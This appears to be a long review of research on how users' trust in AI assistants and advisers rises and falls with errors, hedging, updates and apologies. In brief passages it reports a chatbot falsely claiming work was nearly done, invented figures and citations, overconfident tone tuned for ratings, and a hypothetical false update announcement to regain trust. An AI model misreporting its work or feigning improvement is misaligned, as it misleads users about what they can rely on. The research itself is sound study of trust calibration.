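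The figure of 73 is slightly too low because the formula assumes that she stops at exactly 20 to 1. The error that takes her past that point usually takes her well past it, so the true average is nearer 87. How long she waits also depends on luck, since two errors among the first seven answers would be enough, but a run of right answers could make the wait much longer.

If she checks one answer in ten, she needs to ask about 730 questions to check 73 answers. The same formula gives the other rows of this table.

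| True accuracy | Stated confidence | Evidence per checked answer | Checked answers needed | Questions asked, if she checks one in ten |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **60%** | 90% | 0.31 nats | 10 | 100 |
| **80%** | 90% | 0.044 nats | 67 | 670 |
| **95%** | 99% | 0.041 nats | 73 | 730 |
| **98%** | 99% | 0.0039 nats | 765 | 7,650 |

The always-wrong model was much easier to identify. It is ten times as likely to get an answer wrong as a model that is right 90% of the time, and 100 times as likely to get two wrong in a row. Four conversations with feedback therefore gave participants ample evidence against it. The same amount of feedback would be almost no help in telling whether a good assistant is overconfident by four points.

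At her rate of ten questions a month, the renovator would need about six years to ask 730 questions. Checking every answer would cut the time to about seven months. In either case, the checked answers have to be a fair sample of those given with 99% confidence. If she checks only the answers she doubts, she will tend to miss the errors she found convincing.

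## Witnesses, human advisers and weather forecasts

Psychologists were testing whether hedging protects a speaker's credibility long before AI assistants existed. They began with courtroom witnesses, because people tend to believe a confident witness over a hesitant one.

### Two witnesses to a car accident

Tenney, MacCoun, Spellman and colleagues (2007) reported two experiments in *Calibration trumps confidence as a basis for witness credibility*. In one, 103 participants compared two witnesses who gave conflicting accounts of a car accident, one confidently and the other with some doubt. At first, participants found the confident witness more credible. After learning that both witnesses had been mistaken about what they were doing earlier that day, they found the hesitant witness more credible.

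Both witnesses had made a mistake, so the mistake alone gave participants no reason to switch. The witnesses differed in how sure they had sounded. Tenney and colleagues suggest that listeners infer how well calibrated a speaker is. A witness who was sure of a false detail may be just as wrongly sure about the crash, while one who doubted it seems to know the limits of her memory.

In a 2008 follow-up, also about two opposing witnesses to a car accident, MacCoun, Spellman and Tenney found that neither confidence nor accuracy alone explained whom people believed. Participants preferred the witness whose confidence matched her accuracy. They concluded that speakers' credibility depends on whether their beliefs were justified. If so, a confident error should harm a speaker's credibility less when the speaker had good evidence for it.

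Judging witnesses by how well their confidence matches their accuracy seems to take some sophistication. In four experiments reported in *Accuracy, Confidence, and Calibration*, adults and children aged five and six both took account of an informant's confidence and accuracy, but only the adults discredited informants for a poor match between the two.

The witnesses in the 2007 and 2008 experiments were hypothetical, so participants lost nothing by believing the wrong one. Researchers then studied advisers to find out whether a hedge still helps when people have something at stake and see several errors.

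### Five errors in a row from a human adviser

In *Cheap talk and credibility*, Sah, Moore and MacCoun (2013) asked people to guess strangers' weights from photographs of their heads and shoulders. Better guesses earned more tickets in a lottery for $100 prizes. Each participant also received estimates from a fictional adviser who had supposedly seen the whole body. The adviser named a ten-pound range and stated either about 95% or about 30% confidence in it.

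In the second of two studies, 377 people judged five photographs each. Their adviser was either right every time or wrong every time. Some participants learned after each photograph how close the adviser had been, while others never did. At the end, participants rated the adviser's credibility, a measure that combined trust, competence, reliability and similar qualities.

| Average credibility (out of 5) | Accuracy never revealed | Known to be right five times | Known to be wrong five times |
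|---|---|---|---|
| **About 95% confident** | 3.54 | 4.41 | 2.39 |
| **About 30% confident** | 3.20 | 4.27 | 2.98 |

The confident adviser scored 1.15 points lower when five errors were known than when nobody had revealed the adviser's accuracy. For the hesitant adviser, the difference was only 0.22 points. These comparisons are between separate groups, but they show how much hedging helped. With the errors known, the hesitant adviser also had a better reputation than the confident one, by 0.59 points. In the screenshot experiment with chatbots, by contrast, ratings might have fallen less after a hedged error only because they started lower.

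The accurate adviser who hedged was badly underconfident, since someone whose 30% confidence was well calibrated would be right five times in a row only about once in 400 attempts. Participants still rated this adviser only 0.14 points below the confident one, a difference that could easily be due to chance. In the first study, with 184 people, the penalty for underconfidence was larger and statistically significant (3.67 against 4.00), but still smaller than the penalty for confident errors (2.23 against 2.84).

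Sah and colleagues measured an adviser's influence by how far participants moved from their first guess towards the adviser's. When participants knew the adviser's record, they moved 82% of the way towards an accurate adviser's guess and 53% of the way towards an inaccurate one's. The adviser's apparent confidence made no significant difference. Participants thought less of an overconfident adviser than of an equally inaccurate one who had hedged, but did not clearly rely on the overconfident adviser less.

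### Losing a reputation and gaining one

Yaniv and Kleinberger (2000) write in *Advice Taking in Decision Making* that an adviser's reputation may be easier to lose than to gain. They measured how much weight people gave to advice in three studies, and how much people would pay for it in a fourth. People gave advice less weight than their own opinions. They formed views of advisers quickly and then revised them asymmetrically. Yaniv and Kleinberger connect this asymmetry with a general tendency to give bad information about a person more weight than good information.

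The weight-guessing results suggest that the asymmetry depends on how confident the adviser sounded. Compared with advisers of unknown accuracy, the confident adviser lost 1.15 points after five errors and gained 0.87 after five right answers, while the hesitant adviser lost 0.22 and gained 1.07. Errors counted more against the confident adviser, as in the calculations for the renovator's assistant.

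An adviser's reputation also depends on the order in which people see good and bad advice, and on what others have told them. In an experiment on online financial advice, *First Impressions Matter* found that people more often followed advisers who gave good advice before bad. The Society for Personality and Social Psychology describes an experiment in which a second group received a first group's ratings of advisers. The first group's ratings were too optimistic, and the second group became even more optimistic. A new user of an AI assistant may likewise hear about its reputation before she has a chance to test it.

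### Salting the roads

Weather forecasters routinely express uncertainty in numbers, and people soon find out what the weather was. LeClerc (2014) used these conditions to study trust over a long series of forecasts in *Communicating Weather and Climate Uncertainty*. He and Susan Joslyn also published the main experiments as papers in 2012 and 2015.

In the first experiment, 304 people played the manager of a company that keeps a town's roads free of ice. On each of 120 winter nights, they chose whether to salt the roads for $1,000. If they didn't and the temperature fell to freezing, they paid a $6,000 penalty. These sums were virtual, but participants could win a few real dollars by playing well.

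Everyone saw a forecast of the night's lowest temperature, and one group saw nothing else. Two groups also saw the chance of freezing, either as a percentage or as a number of days out of 100. A fourth group also saw a computer's recommendation on whether to salt. Participants learned the actual temperature after each decision and rated their trust at the end of every 30-night month. The forecasts missed the actual temperature by an average of 3.3°F for half the game and 6.5°F for the other half.

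Among people who saw the better forecasts first, trust averaged 2.58 out of 5 when forecasts gave uncertainty as percentages, 2.82 when they gave it as frequencies, and 2.14 when they gave only the temperature. But LeClerc found no significant difference in how far trust fell when the forecasts got worse. He describes uncertainty estimates as insulation against distrust, which goes further than this result supports.

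Seeing the chance of freezing helped people make decisions when the forecasts got worse. The average expected loss from imperfect decisions grew by about $380 a night for people who saw only temperatures, and by $230 to $265 for those who also saw the chance of freezing. That chance was higher in the period with larger errors. People who could see this salted more often, while those who saw only temperatures salted less. The hedge therefore helped because it contained useful information, and not only because it excused the forecaster's mistakes.

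A bad start lowered people's trust in later, better forecasts. Those who saw the worse forecasts first gave them an average trust rating of 2.02. When the forecasts improved, the rating rose to 2.36, compared with the 2.86 that other participants gave the same forecasts when they saw them first. The rise was statistically significant and closed about 40% of the gap, although LeClerc concludes that lost trust could not be regained. He excluded the final month from the comparison because many participants had run out of virtual money, so the rating reflects about 30 nights of better forecasts. A longer run might have closed more of the gap.

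After this bad start, people who saw the chance of freezing no longer trusted the forecasts significantly more than people who saw only temperatures, and they made no better decisions. Giving a probability seems to have helped a forecaster more when people already had some trust in the forecasts than when the forecaster had to regain it.

### False alarms

The computer's recommendations were financially sound but often looked wrong. Salting costs a sixth of the penalty, so it saves money on average whenever the chance of freezing is above 16.7%. At a 20% chance, salting is the right choice even though the roads will not freeze on four out of five such nights. During the 60 nights with better forecasts, the computer recommended salting 42 times, and the temperature stayed above freezing on 25 of those nights. Participants followed the recommendations for an average of three nights before ignoring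 one.

In a second experiment, some participants read how the computer weighed costs against probabilities, and others read why its recommendations would pay off in the long run. Neither explanation had a significant effect on trust or on the quality of decisions.

In *The Cry Wolf Effect and Weather-Related Decision Making*, LeClerc and Joslyn (2015) then tested whether fewer false alarms would help. They varied how likely a freeze had to be before the computer recommended salting. The penalty in this version was $5,000, so the most profitable threshold was 20%. The experiment covered 60 nights, 18 of them freezing, and the analysis included 354 people. The table shows their trust ratings on a six-point scale. It also shows the number of missed freezes and the cost of always obeying the computer, both calculated from the design described in LeClerc's dissertation.

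| Computer recommends salting at | Recommendations to salt | False alarms | Missed freezes | Cost of always obeying | Trust, recommendation only | Trust, with chance of freezing |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **10% or more** | 56 | 38 | 0 | $56,000 | 2.29 | 2.38 |
| **20% or more** | 45 | 29 | 2 | $55,000 | 2.42 | 2.83 |
| **30% or more** | 30 | 18 | 6 | $60,000 | 2.69 | 2.77 |
| **40% or more** | 15 | 8 | 11 | $70,000 | 2.57 | 2.94 |

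Trust generally rose as false alarms became rarer. Averaged over both kinds of forecast, it was 2.33 at the lowest threshold and 2.76 at the highest, where the computer missed 11 of the 18 freezes. But these ratings were a poor guide to whether participants found the advice worth following. The computer influenced them most at the two middle thresholds. At the highest, their decisions matched its recommendations no more often than those of people who never saw them would have by chance.

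Showing the chance of freezing beside the recommendation led to better decisions and raised average trust modestly, from 2.49 to 2.74. It gave people more information without suppressing warnings, so the computer did not miss more freezes.

An AI assistant faces a similar choice when it hedges, because hedging a correct answer is like giving a false alarm, and stating a wrong answer confidently is like failing to forecast a freeze. Three of the renovator's six hedged answers were right, so half of her warnings were false alarms. If the assistant hedged less, she might trust it more for a while, but more of its errors would come without a warning. If it expressed its uncertainty as a percentage, she could at least decide which risks justified a phone call.

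### What differs with an AI assistant

A witness chooses how sure to sound, and listeners can blame her for claiming too much. Users may not see an assistant's tone as a choice. If they think chatbots just write confidently, they might not blame an assistant more for an error it stated without hedging. This could partly explain why stated confidence mattered so little in the chatbot experiment, although the experiment did not test this. Users also rarely know what evidence lies behind an answer, so they can't easily judge whether the assistant's confidence was justified.

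Many participants in the salting game treated a forecast as uncertain even when it gave only a temperature. Among those who described a temperature cutoff for salting, the most common was 34°F, two degrees above freezing. Participants had presumably learned from years of forecasts to leave a margin. New users of an assistant have no such experience and may well overestimate its accuracy, as Steyvers and colleagues found.

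The largest difference is how often people discover errors. People know by morning whether tonight's forecast was right, but the renovator may never learn whether her plaster needed four weeks to dry. In the weight-guessing study, people who received no feedback could not tell accurate advisers from inaccurate ones. They moved 93% of the way towards the estimates of confident advisers and 60% of the way towards those of hesitant advisers.

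Letting people check the adviser's accuracy did not solve this problem. A third group could buy feedback on it for one lottery ticket per photograph. Sah and colleagues found that people with a hesitant adviser bought feedback 1.58 times out of five on average, compared with 0.63 times for those with a confident adviser. Checking the hesitant adviser more often is sensible if both are well calibrated, since feedback on an adviser who is right 95% of the time adds little information. But people who assume a confident adviser is well calibrated will seldom buy the feedback that could show otherwise.

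Participants who never bought feedback moved 83% of the way towards a confident adviser's advice and 42% of the way towards a hesitant adviser's. Among those who bought it at least once, the adviser's confidence made no difference to how far they moved. Participants chose whether to buy feedback, so the two groups may have differed in other ways, but the pattern fits the results for people randomly assigned to receive feedback or not.

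These figures show roughly when hedging protects the reputation of an adviser who is wrong. If nobody finds out, an adviser who hedges is rated 0.34 points less credible than a confident one (3.20 against 3.54). If people do find out, the adviser who hedges is rated 0.59 points more credible (2.98 against 2.39). Hedging therefore improves average credibility only if more than about 37% of listeners discover the errors. In the group that had to pay, 35% of people with a confident adviser checked even once. A developer who adjusted an assistant's tone to get the best user ratings could have the same incentive to make it sound sure, even when it was likely to be wrong.

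## Trust over weeks and months of ordinary use

Most of the experiments described so far lasted minutes, and researchers usually fixed the advice beforehand. A few studies have followed people using real language models for days or months, which is closer to the renovator's situation. The first four described here did not measure the assistant's stated confidence, so they can show whether trust rises or falls with use, but not whether people learn how reliable hedged answers are.

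### Ten days with a programming assistant

For *Evolution of Programmers' Trust in Generative AI Programming Assistants* (2025), Shah, Porter and colleagues surveyed 71 computer science students at the University of California, San Diego. They surveyed the students before and after an 80-minute class on GitHub Copilot, an assistant that writes and explains code, and again after a ten-day project in which the students used it to add a feature to a large existing program. About half had never used Copilot before.

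| Students' own account of their trust | Rose | Stayed the same | Fell |
|---|---|---|---|
| **After the class** | 49.3% | 33.8% | 16.9% |
| **After the project** | 39.4% | 23.9% | 36.6% |

Students reported falls in trust about twice as often after the project as after the class, and the overall shift was statistically significant (p = .03). But average agreement with "Overall, I trust GitHub Copilot" rose slightly, from 2.96 out of 5 to 3.08 and then 3.15, changes small enough to be due to chance. Longer use mainly made the students' levels of trust diverge. Of the 35 whose trust rose during the class, 17 said it rose again during the project and 14 said it fell.

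Programmers get unusually good feedback because they can run the code and see whether it works. Among students whose trust rose during the project, 57% mentioned correct code, and among those whose trust fell, 54% mentioned incorrect code. All of them worked on the same task with the same assistant, but it was right more often for some than for others.

The early rise is harder to interpret because the instructor had also explained how language models work and shown Copilot both succeeding and failing. Students' answers changed most on whether they understood Copilot well enough to know what it would do next. Average agreement rose from 2.59 to 3.58 during the class and reached 3.83 after the project, although students' overall trust had hardly changed.

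### When errors are harder to see

People can also come to value advice that nobody can mark right or wrong. Akbulut, Breuch and colleagues (2026), in *Tailored to you*, had 992 people talk to a language model about relationships for 15 to 20 minutes a day over five days. Participants came to rate the model as more competent and more useful, and became more willing to take its advice. From the first day to the last, perceived competence rose by about 0.6 times the ordinary day-to-day variation in a person's ratings, and willingness to take advice rose by about 0.3 times. Some of the advice may have worked, but familiarity alone could also explain the increases.

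*What Shapes User Trust in ChatGPT?* (2025) surveyed 115 people, mostly young adults, and also found that more frequent users trusted ChatGPT more. Participants who better understood how language models work trusted it less. The survey cannot show whether using ChatGPT raises trust or trust leads people to use it more.

*Dialogues with AI Reduce Beliefs in Misinformation* (Rani, Danry and colleagues, 2026) followed 67 people through three sessions over a month. In each session, participants judged whether four news items were real or fake, discussed them with a chatbot built on OpenAI's GPT-4o, and judged them again. They then judged new items alone. The researchers had tested the chatbot on the items and removed the six it got wrong, so it was unusually reliable on the rest.

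Discussing an item with the chatbot raised accuracy by about 21 percentage points. Over the month, participants also agreed with the chatbot more, using phrases such as "you're right" and "that makes sense". By the researchers' count, agreement reached 28.5% of conversational behaviour in the last session. The paper gives the starting figure as 23.0% in a figure caption and 20.9% in the main text. Questioning rose from 12.8% to 17.7%, then fell to 15.6%, but only the rise was statistically significant.

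It was sensible for participants to agree more often with a chatbot that was nearly always right, but they also became less accurate without it. Their accuracy on new items just after using the chatbot was 15.3 points lower in the last session than in the first. At the start of sessions, before they had used it, their accuracy fell by 6.8 points, which could have been chance. The study had no comparison group without a chatbot, so boredom or fatigue may explain some of the drop. If participants' own ability did decline, they would also find it harder to notice when the chatbot was wrong.

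Rani and colleagues counted phrases such as "it seems" and "this suggests" in the chatbot's messages, but did not measure its stated confidence. People agreed more even as these phrases rose from 16.9% to 24.8% and the chatbot's wording became more tentative. However, the researchers counted the phrases as signs of independent reasoning, and they did not compare how people reacted to tentative and firm messages.

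The averages hide large differences between people. From participants' written comments, the researchers judged that 27% had moved from scepticism towards confidence in the AI, 12% had become more sceptical, and 21% had come to depend on it. The other 40% kept much the same attitude. These groups are not clear-cut, as the paper uses one participant's remark about being "fairly passive" to illustrate both growing scepticism and growing dependence.

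*AI, Metacognition, and the Verification Bottleneck* (Hümmer, Durner and colleagues, 2026) is the longest and smallest of the four studies. It surveyed students and staff at a German institute three times over six months. The first survey had 21 respondents, the second 36 and the third 23, and they were partly different people.

| | First survey | Second survey | Third survey |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Used AI daily** | 52% | 64% | 96% |
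| **Average rating of AI's reliability (out of 8)** | 4.1 | 5.0 | 4.9 |
| **Felt able to check solutions to difficult problems** | 85.7% | 91.4% | 68.1% |

Hümmer and colleagues see a paradox in people relying on AI most for difficult problems while becoming less sure that they could check the results. But the number who were sure fell only from roughly 18 of 21 people in the first survey to 15 of 22 in the third, which could easily be chance. The AI tools may also have improved over the six months, so a higher reliability rating could reflect a better product rather than greater trust in the same one.

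### How often users question an answer

People may not check answers the way they say they do. In *Signals, Evidence, and Context*, Biswas and Lin (2026) analysed 489,283 pairs of AI answers and users' next messages from two collections of real conversations. In 368,644 of these pairs, the user was replying to a claim or recommendation that could be checked. Users questioned the answer in 28.7% of these replies and carried on in the rest. Biswas and Lin call the questioning "checking" when users asked for evidence or confirmation ("Are you sure?") and "challenging" when they disputed the answer or offered a correction.

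The next table shows how these reactions varied with features of the answer. A figure of 1.10 means the ratio of checking to accepting was 10% higher when the feature was present, after adjusting for differences such as topic and answer length.

| Feature of the answer | Checking, relative to accepting | Challenging, relative to accepting |
|---|---|---|
| **Expression of uncertainty** | 1.10 | 1.04 |
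| **Suggestion to verify the answer** | 1.23 | 1.24 |
| **Web address** | 1.73 | 1.86 |
| **Refusal** | 1.83 | 2.09 |

Hedges made little difference to how often users questioned answers. Users questioned 28.7% of answers on average, and a hedge would raise that to only about 30%. This looks very different from the result in *Relying on the Unreliable*, where reliance ranged from 4% to 96% depending on the wording.

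One likely reason is that hedges are so common. Biswas and Lin used lists of phrases to detect uncertainty and found it in 62% of answers from xAI's Grok. Hedges that appear in most answers do little to help users decide which answers to doubt. The lists may have counted routine qualifications that users wouldn't take as warnings.

Users may also respond to hedges in ways that the records don't show. The renovator might read "I'm not sure", phone an electrician, and then ask the assistant about paint. Biswas and Lin would count her as accepting the answer about wiring. Conversely, a user who asks "Are you sure?" has questioned the answer but gets only another answer from the same assistant, not outside feedback.

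The effect of a hedge also depended on the task. In conversations that began with a request for technical help, users were slightly more likely to check an uncertain answer (1.08) but less likely to challenge it (0.86). Perhaps they saw less need to object when the assistant had already admitted doubt. When people were looking for information, a refusal nearly tripled the ratio of challenging to accepting.

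Questioning was concentrated in certain conversations. In the most sceptical tenth of conversations with at least five relevant exchanges, users questioned more than 70% of answers. Across all conversations, users were 25.5 percentage points more likely to question an answer if they had questioned the previous one, but most of this gap came from differences between conversations. Within a single conversation, the estimates ranged from a 3-point decrease to an 8-point increase, depending on the method and sample. There was therefore little sign that questioning one answer made users generally suspicious of later ones. The data do not link a person's conversations over time, so they cannot show whether users learn to ignore hedges.

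### Do people really grant and withdraw trust?

Beacock, Xu and colleagues (2026) argue in *AI usage patterns are shaped by perceived gains in human agency* that chatbot users weigh the consequences of possible errors against gains in agency, meaning their ability to act and shape their own lives. Researchers usually assume that people come to trust an assistant when it performs well and lose trust when it makes mistakes, but Beacock, Xu and colleagues argue that this does not describe how people use chatbots.

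The evidence comes from 51 daily chatbot users in the United States, Germany and Singapore. Participants recorded short videos about three experiences with AI, then spent about two hours with an interviewer in their home or office. The researchers interviewed 12 of them again. Many participants described serious errors that had not changed how much they used AI.

Rhonda, a business owner, asked a chatbot to build a presentation for investors. It kept telling her the work was nearly done, then failed ten hours before the meeting. She made the presentation herself but kept using the chatbot, which she credited with helping her leave a religious cult. Sal, a medical student, got investment advice from a chatbot and noticed only after a long conversation that it contained an invented figure. He said, "Trust can't be broken because I never had it in the first place."

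Beacock and colleagues also report that people's enthusiasm often surged early, whereas the usual theory predicts that trust builds gradually through good performance. *Generative Confidants* (Volpato, Stumpf and DeBruine, 2026) offers partial support from diaries, chat transcripts and interviews with 24 people who often used AI for emotional support. The participants' trust grew out of familiarity and a sense of control over the conversation, neither of which requires a record of correct answers.

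Defenders of the usual view can object that Beacock and colleagues recruited only people who used a chatbot every day, which excluded anyone who had given up after a bad error. In the screenshot experiment by Warren and colleagues, people who had just seen an error said they were much less likely to use the chatbot. Some of them might have stopped, and a study of daily users would not include them. Beacock and colleagues acknowledge that their small sample isn't representative and that interviews cannot establish causes.

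The defender can also point out that relying on an assistant is different from trusting it. Sal's remark fits this usual distinction, since he distrusted the chatbot but found it useful. Performance still affected some participants' choices. Teddy, a salesman, switched to DeepSeek when ChatGPT got stuck on a task.

Weighing gains against errors also requires some estimate of how likely an error is. Suppose that acting on a right answer gains *G* and acting on a wrong one costs *L*. Acting is worthwhile on average when the chance that the answer is right exceeds:

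*L* / (*G* + *L*)

In the earlier example of a $20 gain and a $100 loss, this threshold was 83%, so the peeling paint was enough to stop the renovator acting on unchecked answers. If the gain were $400, the threshold would be only 20%, and she should carry on as before. Her trust would have fallen just as much, but her behaviour would not show it. Rhonda could therefore have lost much of her trust in the assistant and still kept using it.

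People do report losing trust when asked directly. Ryser, Allwein and Schlippe (2025), in *Calibrated Trust in Dealing with LLM Hallucinations*, surveyed 192 people, nearly all of them users of language models, about plausible but false answers. Of the users, 49% said such errors had not changed their trust, 20% reported a slight drop and 31% a large one. The survey included an example of a false answer, and some people said the example itself had shaken their trust. Others adjusted their trust to the stakes. One respondent trusted the information completely when a mistake would be acceptable, but only 70–80% when it had to be correct.

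This reply answers the claim that performance no longer matters, but not the whole objection. Some participants kept using AI because it made them feel more capable, and one wrong answer may not change that feeling much. Beacock and colleagues warn that the feeling could be mistaken. Researchers who treat continued use as a measure of trust could then overestimate both how much people believe the answers and how much the answers help them. To settle the dispute, a study would need to recruit new users, keep in touch with those who quit, and record separately whether people use the assistant and whether they act on its answers.

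### When an update changes the assistant

A track record can mislead even a careful user if the developer replaces the model. Bansal, Nushi and colleagues (2019) showed in *Updates in Human-AI Teams* that replacing a model with a more accurate one can make its user do worse. They also describe the experiment in *A Case for Backward Compatibility for Human-AI Teams* (2019).

Online workers had to decide whether each of 150 objects was defective, and an AI called Marvin recommended an answer for each. Workers gained 4 cents for accepting a correct recommendation and lost 16 cents for accepting a wrong one. They could instead have the answer computed reliably, which earned nothing. Marvin was right 80% of the time at first, so always accepting its recommendations would also earn nothing on average. To make money, workers had to learn which objects it got wrong, such as blue squares.

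Halfway through, an update raised Marvin's accuracy to 85%. For some workers, the new version made errors only on some of the objects that the old one had got wrong, such as *small* blue squares. Bansal and colleagues call this a compatible update. For others, the new version made errors on objects that the old one had classified correctly.

The payoffs show how much such new errors could cost a worker who had learned the old version's errors perfectly, if an incompatible update replaced those errors with entirely different ones.

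| | Right recommendations accepted | Wrong recommendations accepted | Average earnings per object |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Before the update** | 80% | 0% | 3.2¢ |
| **Compatible update, old habits** | 80% | 0% | 3.2¢ |
| **Incompatible update, old habits** | 65% | 15% | 0.2¢ |
| **Either update, new errors learned** | 85% | 0% | 3.4¢ |

In the experiment, compatible updates improved workers' results, while incompatible ones left them worse off than no update. Performance fell after an incompatible update, then stabilized as workers learned the AI's new errors.

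Bansal and colleagues also measured compatibility as the share of the old version's right answers that the new version still gets right. They trained models to predict reoffending, hospital deaths and loan defaults, first on 200 examples and then on 5,000. The later models were better overall but kept only 40% to 76% of the earlier models' right answers. Adding a penalty for new errors during training made updates more compatible but sometimes less accurate. In *Personalization in Human-AI Teams* (2020), Martinez, Gal and colleagues tailored this penalty to individual users. This improved the trade-off between compatibility and accuracy by about 20% on average, and by much more for some users, but they tested it computationally and did not run another experiment on how people adapt.

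Just as Marvin's users learned which objects to doubt, users of an assistant that states its confidence can learn which confidence levels to doubt, and an update can make that knowledge obsolete too. In the dots experiment by Li and Steyvers, the best rule for the overconfident AI was to accept only answers above 75% confidence. If an update had replaced it with the equally accurate but underconfident AI, a user who kept this rule would have rejected about 99% of the new AI's right answers, according to a calculation from the published settings.

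People in both experiments saw the outcome of every decision, so they could soon have noticed a change. The renovator sees few outcomes. If she needs dozens of checked answers to learn whether the assistant is right only 95% of the time when it says 99%, the developer may well release a new version before she finds out. Some updates change an assistant's behaviour a great deal, as happened when guessing fell between GPT-5.6 Sol and GPT-6 Astra.

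## Apologies, explanations and other attempts to restore trust

*Trust repair* is any attempt to restore trust after an error. It may consist only of words, such as an apology, or of better answers, which help only if the user can see the improvement. News of an update can also restore trust lost after errors, although the update itself can make what the user knows about the assistant out of date.

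### Four messages after a bad stretch

*Trust Development and Repair in AI-Assisted Decision-Making during Complementary Expertise* (Pareek, Velloso and Goncalves, 2024) compared four messages in an experiment with 300 people. Each person judged whether a simulated AI had labelled 30 images correctly, and received no feedback. Half of the participants saw shapes and the other half saw animals. The AI labelled 80% of the first ten images correctly, 20% of the next ten and 80% of the last ten. The paper's example label reads "I am certain this animal is a Kakapo", so the AI probably expressed certainty even when it was wrong.

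Half of the images showed familiar things, such as a rectangle or a horse, and the rest showed rare animals or made-up shapes. Participants correctly judged 99.7% of the labels on familiar shapes and 90% of those on familiar animals, but only about half of the labels on unfamiliar images. They therefore used the AI's performance on familiar images to judge its labels on unfamiliar ones. After a correct label on a familiar image, their odds of accepting the label on the next unfamiliar image were about 1.6 times as high as after an incorrect one. Someone who accepted 50% of such labels after an incorrect label would accept just over 60% after a correct one.

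The bad stretch lowered trust from 3.94 to 3.20 on a seven-point scale in the shapes task, and from 4.42 to 3.72 in the animals task. Four-fifths of the participants then read a message in which the AI acknowledged the loss of trust and said it hoped to regain it. Depending on the group, the AI also expressed regret, denied responsibility, promised to do better or announced an update to its underlying model. The rest read no message. The table compares each message group's trust after the last ten images with that of the group that read no message, adjusted for participants' earlier trust. Some figures come from subtracting one published difference from another.

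| Message | Shapes | Animals |
|---|---|---|
| **Model update** | +0.71 | +0.72 |
| **Apology** | +0.32 | +0.26 |
| **Promise** | +0.04 | −0.03 |
| **Denial** | −0.24 | −0.34 |

Telling participants about an update raised trust by about as much as the period of mistakes had lowered it. Pareek and colleagues also describe the apology as effective, but they report a significant advantage only over the denial, not over no message. The denial seems to have backfired because participants had seen the mistakes for themselves. One said the denial made the AI look deceptive.

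Unlike an apology, an update gives users a reason to disregard the AI's old track record, because it suggests that a different model is now answering. But the AI's accuracy rose to 80% in every group, so the experiment did not test what happens when an announced update changes nothing. A false announcement might raise trust just as much at first. Pareek and colleagues also compared the messages only on trust ratings, so the effect on how often people accepted the AI's labels is unknown.

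### Better answers that users can see

Trust recovered only partly in the group that read no message, although participants had good evidence that the AI had improved. At 80% accuracy, about four of the five familiar images in the last stretch had correct labels. An AI that is right 80% of the time is four times as likely to give a correct label as one that is right 20% of the time, and a quarter as likely to give a wrong one. Four correct labels and one wrong one are therefore 64 times as likely from the more accurate AI. Some caution was still reasonable, because an AI that has suddenly become worse once could do so again.

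Smaller improvements are much harder to see. Suppose an update raises the accuracy of the renovator's assistant from 60% to 90%. The average evidence for the improvement from each answer she checks is:

0.9 × ln(0.9/0.6) + 0.1 × ln(0.1/0.4) = 0.23 nats

She would need to check about 13 answers to reach odds of 20 to 1 that the assistant had improved. If she asks ten questions a month and checks one of the answers, that would take over a year. The developer could tell her about the improvement immediately, but she would have to trust the developer's claim.

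She could learn faster by asking about subjects she knows well, as participants did with the familiar images. Pareek and colleagues warn that this can mislead people when an AI's accuracy differs between familiar and unfamiliar subjects. For example, an assistant that has become excellent at explaining paint may not have improved at explaining wiring.

### Broken promises in a money game

Schweitzer, Hershey and Bradlow (2006), in *Promises and lies*, studied trust repair between people in a game with money at stake. Their 262 participants played seven rounds with a partner they didn't know was fictional. In each round, a participant could keep $6 or pass it to the partner. If passed, the money tripled to $18 and the partner decided how much to return. The partner returned nothing in the first two rounds and $9 in each of the other five. Participants learned what the partner had chosen even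 when they had kept their money.

Before each of the first two rounds, half of the participants received a message in which the partner falsely offered to return $12. Before the third round, some participants received an apology, a promise to return $9 every time, or both. The next table shows the estimated effects, in percentage points, of these messages on how often people passed their money.

| | Round 3 | Round 4 | Round 5 | Round 6 |
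|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Apology, no earlier lies** | +6 | +7 | +4 | +2 |
| **Promise, no earlier lies** | +58 | +35 | +15 | +7 |
| **Promise after lies** | +7 | +12 | +11 | +10 |
| **Lies, no later message** | 0 | −15 | −30 | −36 |

The promise restored trust quickly if the partner had not lied. By the sixth round it made little difference, because people who had received no promise had by then seen the partner return money several times. If the partner had lied, the promise had much less effect at first. The apology made no significant difference, perhaps because it contained no commitment about later rounds.

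Lies did not lower trust further in the third round, when everyone had just seen the partner keep all the money twice, but they slowed the recovery that followed. Schweitzer and colleagues conclude that trust never fully recovers after deception, but four or five rounds of good behaviour are too few to show that. Their estimate of a permanent 37-point gap comes from extending a fitted curve beyond the end of the game. The lies had also persuaded more people to pass their money in the second round and lose it, and those losses may have caused some of the lasting damage.

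This promise worked much better than the one in the image experiment. A partner who kept the money can decide to return it next time, but an AI can't decide to be more accurate. One participant who read the AI's promise had assumed it was already doing its best.

Schweitzer and colleagues acknowledge that the game also made trust easier to rebuild than it would be in ordinary use. Participants who stopped passing money still saw their partner become more generous. If the renovator stops using her assistant, she won't see its answers improve.

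### Incompetence or dishonesty

The money game suggests that recovery depends partly on whether people think they have been deceived. If the renovator blames the bad paint advice on incompetence, she should mainly doubt the assistant's answers to similar questions, and a series of good answers should reassure her. If she blames it on dishonesty, she has reason to doubt everything the assistant tells her, including its hedges and apologies. Good answers would then reassure her less, because a dishonest adviser can tell the truth when it suits them.

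The repair that works best also depends on whether people blame a lack of competence or a lack of integrity. In a 2004 experiment that Schweitzer and colleagues summarize, Kim, Ferrin, Cooper and Dirks showed people interviews with a job candidate accused of filing an incorrect tax return. People trusted the candidate more after an apology than after a denial when the accusation was incompetence, but the reverse was true when it was a breach of integrity. Sebo, Krishnamurthi and Scassellati (2019), in *I don't believe you*, made a similar comparison with 82 people and a robot that broke a promise during a game. According to *When Robots Say No* (2025), they found that an apology can help when people blame a lack of competence.

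A confident error doesn't fit neatly into either category. Like the partner's offer of $12, it gives someone a false assurance, but an assistant has no obvious reason to want its advice to fail. In the conversations studied by Jones and colleagues, people who had encountered a model that was always wrong thought deception and honest error about equally likely. In the image experiment, one participant who read about the update became less suspicious that the AI was giving wrong answers on purpose. An explanation may therefore help by making dishonesty seem less likely, even if it doesn't make the AI seem more capable.

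In *Who's Sorry Now*, Ashktorab, Buccella and colleagues (2025) showed 162 people conversations in which a chatbot gave a wrong reservation time, invented a citation or offered career advice based on a gender stereotype. Participants said they would be more willing to trust the chatbot's next response after the wrong time than after either other error. An invented citation may look more like deceit than a wrong time does because it is false evidence.

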